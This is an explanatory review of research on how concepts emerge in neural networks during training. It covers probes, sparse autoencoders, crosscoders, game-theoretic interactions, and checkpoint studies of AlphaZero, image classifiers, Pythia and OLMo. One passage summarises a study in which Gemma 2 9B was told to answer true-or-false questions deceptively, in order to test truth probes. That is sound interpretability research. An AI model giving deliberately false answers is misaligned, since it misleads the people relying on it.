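# How concepts emerge in neural networks during training, and whether they are faithful, sparse and stable

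## What does it mean to say that a neural network has learned a concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a predicted next word or a label. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large body of examples, but this doesn't give anyone a readable account of how the network works. Researchers who work on the emergence of concepts study whether those numbers come to encode recognisable units of knowledge, and when in training each unit appears. If the units are real, a researcher can inspect a half-trained network, list what it has learned so far, and see what it picks up or loses later. Determining whether they are real is harder, partly because researchers use "concept" to mean at least three different things.

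### How a network trains

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*. They start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. The training procedure feeds in a small batch of examples, measures the error of the outputs as a single number called the *loss*, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. It repeats this step a very large number of times, with one batch after another. None of these corrections refers to concepts, so any concepts the network acquires are a by-product of reducing error.

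A neural network computes its output through a series of *layers*. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before and passes a new list to the layer after. These intermediate numbers are the *activations*, and one position in the list is a *neuron*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations vary with the input. The *architecture* is the number and kinds of layers and how they connect. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which works on text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

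Researchers who study training save copies of the network during the run, called *checkpoints*. They also repeat the run with a different *seed*, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, even when they perform equally well. If a concept appears in only one of them, the task probably did not require it.

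A low loss on the training examples does not prove that a network has learned anything general, since it may have memorised them. The standard precaution, described in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), is to train on perhaps 90% of the data and keep the rest as a test set. A network that does about as well on the test set generalises, while one that does much worse has probably *overfitted*, meaning it has captured too much of the noise in the training examples. The gap between training loss and test loss shows that overfitting has happened, but not which of the learned patterns are noise. A trustworthy list of the concepts the network has learned could also identify those patterns.

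Studying checkpoints as well as the finished network can also prevent misinterpretation. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one output class and little else, and they once seemed promising for interpretation. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes later work showing that these neurons are a remnant of early training and do little to explain how a well-performing model works. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for the mechanism by which it classifies images.

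Researchers have succeeded in tracing how induction heads form. These transformer components continue repeated sequences: after A B C A B, they raise the predicted probability of C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes how Olsson and colleagues followed the heads over checkpoints. The heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same window the models became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. The shared timing is weak evidence by itself, but Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer, and one-layer models then acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop. Barez and colleagues caution that in nearly all work of this kind, researchers identify the mechanism after training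 and then trace it back through the saved checkpoints, and that hardly anyone has predicted such a change in advance.

### Three things that researchers call a concept

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the example sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. The example is useful because neither "green" nor "hand" has much to do with inexperience on its own. There are three very different ways to look for the concept in a network that has processed this sentence.

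One approach starts with a concept that people have chosen beforehand, such as "this person is a beginner". A researcher gathers many sentences, labels those that describe a beginner, runs them all through the network and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe predicts the labels of new sentences well, including one that calls a beginner a "green hand", then the activations contain the information that the person is a beginner. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a concept is usually described in words rather than formally defined, and replaces the description with a function that gives the probability that the concept is present in each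 input.

Researchers can also start from the activations, without any labels. Single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers look instead for *features*. In most of this work, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons whose strength varies from input to input. A tool such as the sparse autoencoder finds thousands of candidate features by rewriting activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Someone then reads the texts on which a given feature is strong and decides what concept it represents, such as inexperience.

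*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examines how Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, represents the idiom "a piece of cake". Gomes compared the activations at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with those at the end of "That was easy", using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. By layer 4 the similarity was about 0.6. It stayed below about 0.45 for near-copies such as "a slice of cake", which have almost the same literal meaning but no figurative one. So the figurative meaning is present in the activations by an early layer. But Gomes compared whole lists of activations, so the result does not show that a single feature carries the meaning "easy".

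The remaining approach needs only inputs and outputs, not labels or activations. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends the example to "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", after which a language model should produce "beginner". The method explains the *output score*, *v*, which here is the log odds of "beginner" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the total probability of all other continuations). The researcher masks some of the words by replacing them with a meaningless padding token, then computes *v* again. If "green" and "hand" together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, the surplus is the effect of an *interaction* between them. (The exact formula is the Harsanyi dividend, from cooperative game theory.) The interaction works like a logical AND, because masking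 either word removes the whole effect. In this usage, the concept is the set {green, hand} itself, and "beginner" is a human reader's interpretation of it.

An interaction has no location inside the network. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) explains that a non-zero effect means the function as a whole encodes an AND relationship between the words, although no particular neuron models it. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) count this as a strength in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They report that interactions carry over between inputs and between models in a way that individual neurons do not, and suggest that interactions may be the more fundamental unit.

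The three approaches can give different results for the same network. A probe may detect "beginner" in activations that have no influence on the next word. A network may show a strong interaction between "green" and "hand" even though no single direction in its activations represents inexperience. The approaches can therefore give three different answers about when a network learned the concept, and a claim about timing means little unless the reader knows which kind of concept it concerns.

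### No definition is generally accepted

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they allow for concepts that humans have no words for. This definition is broad enough to cover most of the field, but it doesn't include a method for finding concepts. The related term "feature" has no settled meaning either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among its meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different confusion, between features as components inside the model and features as properties of the input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second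 its content. For example, a direction in the activations would be a vehicle, and the property of being a beginner would be its content. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists don't ask whether cells or organs are the true parts of an animal, and the useful way to divide a network may likewise depend on what one wants to explain or control.

The game-theoretic work, most of it from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, narrows the problem. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the definition of a concept "still an open problem" that involves cognitive science and neuroscience as well as mathematics. They set the cognitive issues aside and ask only whether a fairly small set of primitive patterns can account for a network's outputs. *Explaining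 Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) likewise treats interactions as a simplified definition and does not require them to fit human cognition exactly.

This definition seems reasonable because it turns a vague question into one that experiments can answer, although "concept" now means much less than it does in ordinary speech. Li and Zhang acknowledge that, because the interaction effects add up to the network's output by construction, they might be only a mathematical transformation of that output, with no meaning of their own. They therefore list properties that genuine concepts should have. A few concepts should be enough to explain the network's output on any one input. The same concepts should recur in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task. Each concept should also push the output consistently towards or away from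 a category.

### Faithful, sparse and stable

Three tests apply to all the kinds of concept above. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network does, and not only what looks plausible to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take this distinction from earlier work and illustrate it with an invented system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for each answer. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations would be true. Human approval is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also find no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and argue for treating it as a matter of degree because any explanation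 simpler than the network must leave something out.

Researchers have two ways to test the claim that a network has learned a concept. Those who study activations remove or alter a feature and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Those who study interactions check whether the interaction effects reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. The second check is demanding, but it does not test how the network computes its outputs. Interaction effects depend only on outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on all the masked inputs will have identical interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently.

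An explanation is *sparse* if it needs only a few of the possible concepts. A sentence of *n* words has 2ⁿ subsets, each a possible interaction, so "he is a green hand" has 32 and a twenty-word sentence has over a million. The effects of all these interactions add up to exactly the network's output on every masked input, and the same would be true of any function, even one with random weights. Such an explanation is faithful if only outputs are compared, but it is not sparse at all, which is why Zhang and colleagues base their case for faithfulness on both fidelity and conciseness. Sparsity also depends on the cut-off someone chooses, below which effects are ignored. For features, "few" usually means that few are active on one input, though the full dictionary may hold many thousands.

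A concept is *stable* if it survives changes that should not matter. Barez and colleagues name random seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrases of the input. To judge what a network has learned, the most telling test of stability is to train another network with a different seed or architecture and look for the same concept there. A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so its seed must be distinguished from that of the network it is used to study. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained on identical activations, with only the seed changed, can learn substantially different features. Automatic labelling tools give plausible descriptions even to features from random settings, so a feature may have a convincing label, such as "inexperience", and still be missing when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed.

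*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed in controlled tests that a probe can recover a property with high accuracy even when the task does not need it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, which they gave factual statements and instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They took an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to break its direction down into features. They then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common.

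They then removed small sets of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally small set that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model's answers stayed well-formed, so general damage does not explain the flips. The order of the three groups was the same in five repetitions with different seeds and data samples, although all used the same model and autoencoder. The probe-only features are few and their effect is repeatable, but it is weak, so they are a better guide to what the probe reads than to what decides the model's answer.

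## Do concepts that people can name appear inside a network as it trains?

A probe fitted to a finished network can show that the activations encode that a person is a beginner. To find out when that information appeared, a researcher fits a new probe to each layer at every checkpoint, using the same labelled inputs. The accuracy of each probe on inputs not used to fit it is recorded in a grid of training steps and layers. Since the inputs, labels and fitting procedure stay the same, any difference between two cells beyond noise must come from the network.

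No layer can add information about the input, because everything the network computes follows from the input. Training only changes how easily a predictor, called a probe, can extract a concept. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful enough probe could work out the concept from the raw input, and its success would then not be evidence about the network.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

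AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Any human chess concept inside it must therefore have come from the game and not from people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched its network for such concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a board position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while others score piece mobility or king safety. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the team wrote another 116.

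The positions came from 100,000 recorded human games. Each layer of the network has 16,384 activations, and the probe was a weighted sum of them, trained with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For concepts with a range of values, McGrath and colleagues scored the probe by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was very low at first and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 training steps. It exceeded 0.75 at the tenth of 20 layers by step 64,000 and levelled off around step 128,000 of a million. Scores for many other concepts started to rise at about 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run produced much the same grids, so the timing does not seem to be specific to one run.

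Some concepts never became easy to read, and these disproportionately involved pawns. Others, such as threats, were easiest to read at an early layer and much harder in later layers. The network may use these as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may re-encode them in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Probing only the last layer would have missed them.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all twelve of those where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently has to take them into account. So the probe was measuring something close to Stockfish's evaluation, but not identical to it. In general, a probe can't distinguish the concept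 it was trained to predict from another that usually accompanies it.

The team also asked which concepts best predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who will win. Early in training it was mostly material, meaning the pieces each side has left, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. That is closer to showing that the network uses the concepts, although it is still a correlation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), on a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, combined probes with positions in which a player needs a given concept to win. AlphaZero's results in these positions improved about halfway through training. For one standard pattern, the bridge, information built up in the activations first and became usable in play about 60% of the way through. (In a later chess study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers dropped the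 human labels and searched for new concepts, which four grandmasters then studied.)

### Single units in image classifiers

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, followed named concepts through training without fitting a predictor. They studied image classifiers in which each unit performs the same small computation at every position of the image, so its activations form a coarse map. They compared these maps with images in which people had outlined more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures and other concepts. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they divided the area shared by the marked and outlined regions by the total area the two regions cover. If this ratio was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

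This threshold is lenient, because two equally large regions need to overlap by only about 8%. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to judge the labels. For the units in the last such layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans.

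When AlexNet, an early image classifier, was trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts, detectors for objects and parts began to emerge at about 10,000 of 300,000 iterations. At 256 images per iteration, this is roughly one pass through the training images. Units in the last layer examined did not start as texture detectors and later become object detectors. Three further runs from new random weights ended with similar numbers of detectors, though not necessarily the same ones.

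Bau and colleagues then tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 activations, so that every new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it and classify as well as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so training had aligned individual units with nameable concepts more closely than chance would. A linear probe can weight every unit, so it could do just as well after the rotation. Because a probe can find a concept spread over many units, while Network Dissection finds only concepts that one unit represents, the two methods can disagree about when a concept appears.

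### Why broad distinctions come first

These studies record when concepts appear but do not explain the order. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives an order exactly for a network simple enough to solve mathematically. The network receives an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and learns to predict its properties, such as "can move" or "can fly". It has two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them, so its output is ŷ = W²W¹x, where x is the item and W¹ and W² are the first and second weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would learn differently.

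Everything this network can learn is in the table of correlations between items and properties. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into *modes*. Each mode pairs a division of the items with the properties that go with it, and has a strength *s*. One mode separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, another trees from flowers. The animal–plant mode is stronger because it accounts for more of the data. An earlier analysis, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), showed that different modes repel each other in the weights until they separate, after which each one develops on its own. If the weights start small, learning is slow and the inputs are uncorrelated, the strength *a* that the network has acquired for a mode by time *t* is

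a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the small starting value and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The formula solves a simpler equation for the speed of learning, da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ. The speed is proportional to a, how much of the mode the network already has, because the correction to each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer. It is also proportional to s − a, how much is still missing. Learning is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again, so a follows an S-shaped curve.

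Suppose that the animal–plant mode has strength 3, the bird–fish mode has strength 1, and both start at 0.01. The formula then gives these shares of each mode's final strength:

| Time (in units of τ) | Animals vs plants (s = 3) | Birds vs fish (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 57% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 17% |
| 2 | over 99% | 36% |
| 3 | over 99% | 80% |
| 4 | over 99% | 97% |

The strong mode passes the halfway point at time 0.95 and the weak one at time 2.30. At time 1.5, the network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but has hardly begun to separate birds from fish. A network with a single weight matrix would have learned a little over 63% of both modes by time 1, so the order in which the modes are learned depends on the network's depth as well as the data.

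Because of the gap between the two curves, the network at time 1.5 treats a salmon as an animal but barely distinguishes it from a bird. Its prediction that a salmon can fly therefore rises before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. A checkpoint from this period would contain a mistaken association that no example in the data supports.

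Broad distinctions are learned first here only because they usually have the larger *s*. Saxe and colleagues also construct data in which middle-level categories, such as "bird", are especially unlike each other, and there the middle level is learned first. The theory therefore predicts the order of concepts from their statistical strength, which has to be measured before the theory can be applied.

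There is less evidence from more realistic networks. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar with nested word categories learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. This order matches the prediction, although the hierarchy was built into the grammar. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis of modes to language models and hypothesizes that they learn to tell verbs from other words before they learn tense.

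Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how similarly a network represents the same concept in different contexts. In a network that sees red and blue squares and circles, the direction in its activations that separates squares from circles may differ between red shapes and blue ones. The less the two directions agree, the worse a probe trained on red shapes does on blue ones. In their linear model, the final cosine similarity between the two directions is (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)), where νₓ (for the inputs) and ν_y (for the training targets) measure how strongly particular combinations of shape and colour stand out relative to shape alone. If both are 0.25, the similarity ends at 0.6, and if either is zero it reaches 1. They also trained an image network, in which the similarity rose and fell during training and settled well below 1. A concept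 can therefore be easy to read in one context even though the network has only partly learned a general version of it.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network's training, such as memorisation. If a word is nearly always a noun, a probe can learn the label for that word even if the network does not represent nouns as a class. The usual control, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to give every word a fixed random label and train a second probe on these labels. Nothing in the network can correspond to random labels, so the second probe's accuracy measures only memorisation. Researchers subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels and call the difference *selectivity*. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*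 (2020), object that the control is unlike language because it gives a word the same label every time, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so the control corrects for little else.

Another baseline is the untrained network, which studies of training already have as their first checkpoint. Random weights scramble inputs but mostly keep them distinct, so a probe can often recover some information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a strong artificial disturbance to the activations of one sentence in a list of nine and trained a probe to identify the sentence. In OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time before any training, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3%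 of the time, while the model's own answers were still at the chance level of 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The location of a disturbance is not a concept like "beginner", and this disturbance was four times as large as a typical activation, so the numbers won't carry over to ordinary concepts. But they show how much more accurate a probe can be than the model's own answers when the model can't yet use the information.

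If selectivity rises well above its value in the untrained network, training has made the concept easier to read from the activations. But only an experiment that alters the activations can show whether the network uses the concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with replacing activations in image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes could read little from the activations at those positions, yet replacing them flipped the answer.

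A probe can still help to choose what to change. In Tiwari and colleagues' study of the truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, removing features chosen for both how active they are and how closely they align with the probe flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as removing features chosen for alignment alone. Interventions also have problems. McGrath and colleagues point out that changing whether a queen is open to capture also changes many other facts about the position. Editing the activations directly avoids this, but it may push the network into a state that never occurs in play, which would make its output hard to interpret.

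### Open language models, 2025 and 2026

Several developers now publish checkpoints of their language models, and researchers have begun to probe these. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new runs of Pythia, an open series of models with 154 checkpoints per run, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They probed for seven kinds of linguistic label, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic, and penalised complex probes to limit memorisation. At all sizes, the scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. For most tasks they then stayed level until the end of training at step 143,000, except in the smaller models. The linguistic information that probes can read therefore appears mostly in the first 7% of training, and the curves were very similar across seeds. The directions that the probes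 use kept changing after that, and even at the end of training they turned by around 20 degrees between one analysed checkpoint and the next.

The order in which concepts appear is harder to interpret. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B for four contrasts between nearly identical sentences. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier given only which words occur in a sentence.

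| Contrast | Example | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to "protect" / to "humiliate" | 5,000 | 63% |
| Word order and grammar | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 6,000 | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson points out that the four contrasts appear in exactly the order of how easily the words alone give the answer away, so the order may reflect the test sentences more than any tendency of the model to learn simple moral vocabulary first and grammar last. His better evidence for the third contrast is a transfer test. He trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shares almost no key words with them. In the finished model, the probe was right 84.8% of the time,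 compared with 59.8% for a classifier that sees only words. Over training, its accuracy on this test rose from 55% to about 82% by step 9,000 and then held, which a probe that had only memorised words could not achieve.

Accuracy for the moral words levelled off by step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise a probe could tolerate before it failed. This tolerance kept changing for the rest of the period, but most of the change disappeared once he adjusted for the size of the activations, which differs between layers and affects how much damage a given amount of noise does. The measure therefore provides little evidence that the concept kept developing after step 4,000.

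Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tried to find when training starts to act on a concept. They probed two Pythia models for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints. They measured how sensitive the next-token loss is to changes along each probe's directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the same figure for a probe trained on random labels. This quantity first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But the order depends heavily on how the effect is dated. When they used the step at which half of its total had accumulated, the effect came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

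Their comparisons with behaviour are more informative. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences did so at around step 1,400. Part of the probe's early gain may not reflect agreement, because a predictor that sees only the last word before the verb is right 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached 93%. The models' predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 or 256, then moved away from them as the models began to use more context, but the frequencies remained easy to read from the activations for the rest of training. Wang and colleagues warn that their own measure is not evidence of use either, since it records how sensitive the loss is, not what the model relies on.

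In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) intervened on Pythia models at successive checkpoints. They probed for associations set up in the prompt, then used the probe's reading to steer the model towards the right answer. Probe accuracy rose during training, and the benefit of steering with the probe's reading, negligible at first, grew at two model sizes. However, steering towards the known correct answer already repaired many errors at early checkpoints, so the later gains don't establish that the models gradually came to use the information. The gains may come from a more accurate probe, a model that responds more strongly to steering, or both, and the saved results cannot distinguish these explanations.

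## What do features found without labels show about language-model training?

A probe can only detect concepts that someone has labeled, and a language model may learn many that nobody has. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers can train them on a model's activations at several checkpoints and work out afterwards what each feature represents. But any claim about when a feature appeared depends on how well the autoencoder describes the network at each checkpoint.

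### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a layer represents many more features than it has neurons, an idea known as *superposition*. Each feature has its own direction, and since there are more directions than neurons, some must overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder estimates the directions from a large sample of activations.

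It has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and the two b terms are learned constants. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and together they make up the *dictionary*. Suppose only two features are active, one for inexperience with strength 3 and one for painting with strength 1. The reconstruction is then three times the inexperience direction, plus the painting direction, plus a learned constant. Dictionaries are large. For example, one fitted to a layer of Pythia-160M has 98,304 entries, while the layer has 768 activations per token.

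Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, scaled by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations by using thousands of features at once, which might not mean anything. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some versions use a hard limit instead, such as the *TopK* autoencoder, which keeps the k largest strengths for each token (k is often 32) and sets the rest to zero.

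### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint order their dictionaries arbitrarily, so entry 500 in one doesn't correspond to entry 500 in the next. Matching the entries afterwards is error-prone, since the features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. If an entry has no match at the next checkpoint, the network may have lost the feature or the autoencoder may have missed it.

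A *crosscoder* makes matching unnecessary. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to compare layers and models. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. A crosscoder receives the activations of every checkpoint for the same token in the same text, and combines them into one shared list of feature strengths:

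f = ReLU(W_enc(1) x(1) + W_enc(2) x(2) + … + b_enc)

Here x(1) holds the activations at the first checkpoint, x(2) those at the second, and so on. A separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the shared list. Entry 500 therefore has the same strength on a given token at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction for that entry.

The lengths of these directions date the feature. The crosscoder pays the sparsity charge at every checkpoint, so a long direction is worth its cost only where it reduces the reconstruction error. Where the network does not represent the feature, training shrinks the direction to almost nothing. For two checkpoints, the *relative decoder norm* of feature i is

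‖dᵢ(late)‖ / (‖dᵢ(early)‖ + ‖dᵢ(late)‖)

A feature with length 0.1 at the early checkpoint and 0.9 at the late one scores 0.9, so it mostly formed between the two. A score near 0.5 means both checkpoints have the feature, and a score near 0 means it has faded. With more than two checkpoints, Ge and colleagues divide each of a feature's lengths by its largest length, which gives a curve showing how the feature grows and declines.

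They also checked whether length is a fair measure. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active. The probe's error was smaller when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This confirms that length measures how readable a feature is at a checkpoint. It doesn't confirm that the feature is a real unit of the network, because the labels came from the crosscoder itself.

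A feature's length also doesn't show changes in its direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that fade from features that rotate. A feature that rotates can keep its full length but become useless, because later layers still read the old direction. The paper's case study is an image transformer that learns one task after another, but the same could happen in a language model, and the relative decoder norm would not change.

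### Most features form early

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 training checkpoints. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialised network, weakened sharply and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and reached full strength at various later points. After step 1,000, most features pointed almost at right angles to their earlier direction, and from then on they turned only gradually.

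The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features are forming. In this period, the models' predictions quickly come to match how often single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in text, which agrees with the probing study by Wang and colleagues. Much of the early improvement therefore seems to come from learning these frequencies rather than from new features.

Later features tend to be more complex, but the trend is weak. In a sample of 100 features, complexity as rated by a language model had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The order is clearer among known types of feature in the larger model. Features that respond to the previous token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to the second A in A B … A B, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and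 100,000. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so these steps correspond to 20 to 200 billion tokens. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues followed in other models formed at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The comparison is rough, but many induction features may form long after the first heads that can perform induction.

The output layer also changes most at around step 1,000. This layer, the *unembedding*, has one row of weights for each token, and a token's score is the product of its row with the model's final activations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a crosscoder to these rows instead of to activations, again at 32 checkpoints. They measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in the length and direction of features. In three Pythia models, the six coincided most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600,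 more than chance would explain. A test that did not use the crosscoder gave a similar date. Probes for 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, performed at chance on the untrained rows of Pythia-160M, but all 35 categories were readable by step 1,000.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their first two checkpoints are steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't tell when a change happened within those 1,000 steps.

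These methods agree, which is reassuring, but the results above all come from Pythia models, which share their training data and much of their training recipe. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different recipe, He and colleagues found that the output layer changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the way through the main training stage, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Most features may form early in other models too, but the timing at step 1,000 is probably specific to Pythia.

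### How long features last

Most features that form during training seem to last. Ge and colleagues report that the majority were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This figure understates how long features last, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and never fades is present at only the remaining 21, or 66%.

Stecher and colleagues found that features lasted for a much shorter time. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to 20,000 tokens, then paired features from successive dictionaries to maximize the total correlation across pairs, accepting a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features that responded to the widest range of tokens at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those that responded to the narrowest range. The figures for Pythia-410M were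 38% and 0.4%.

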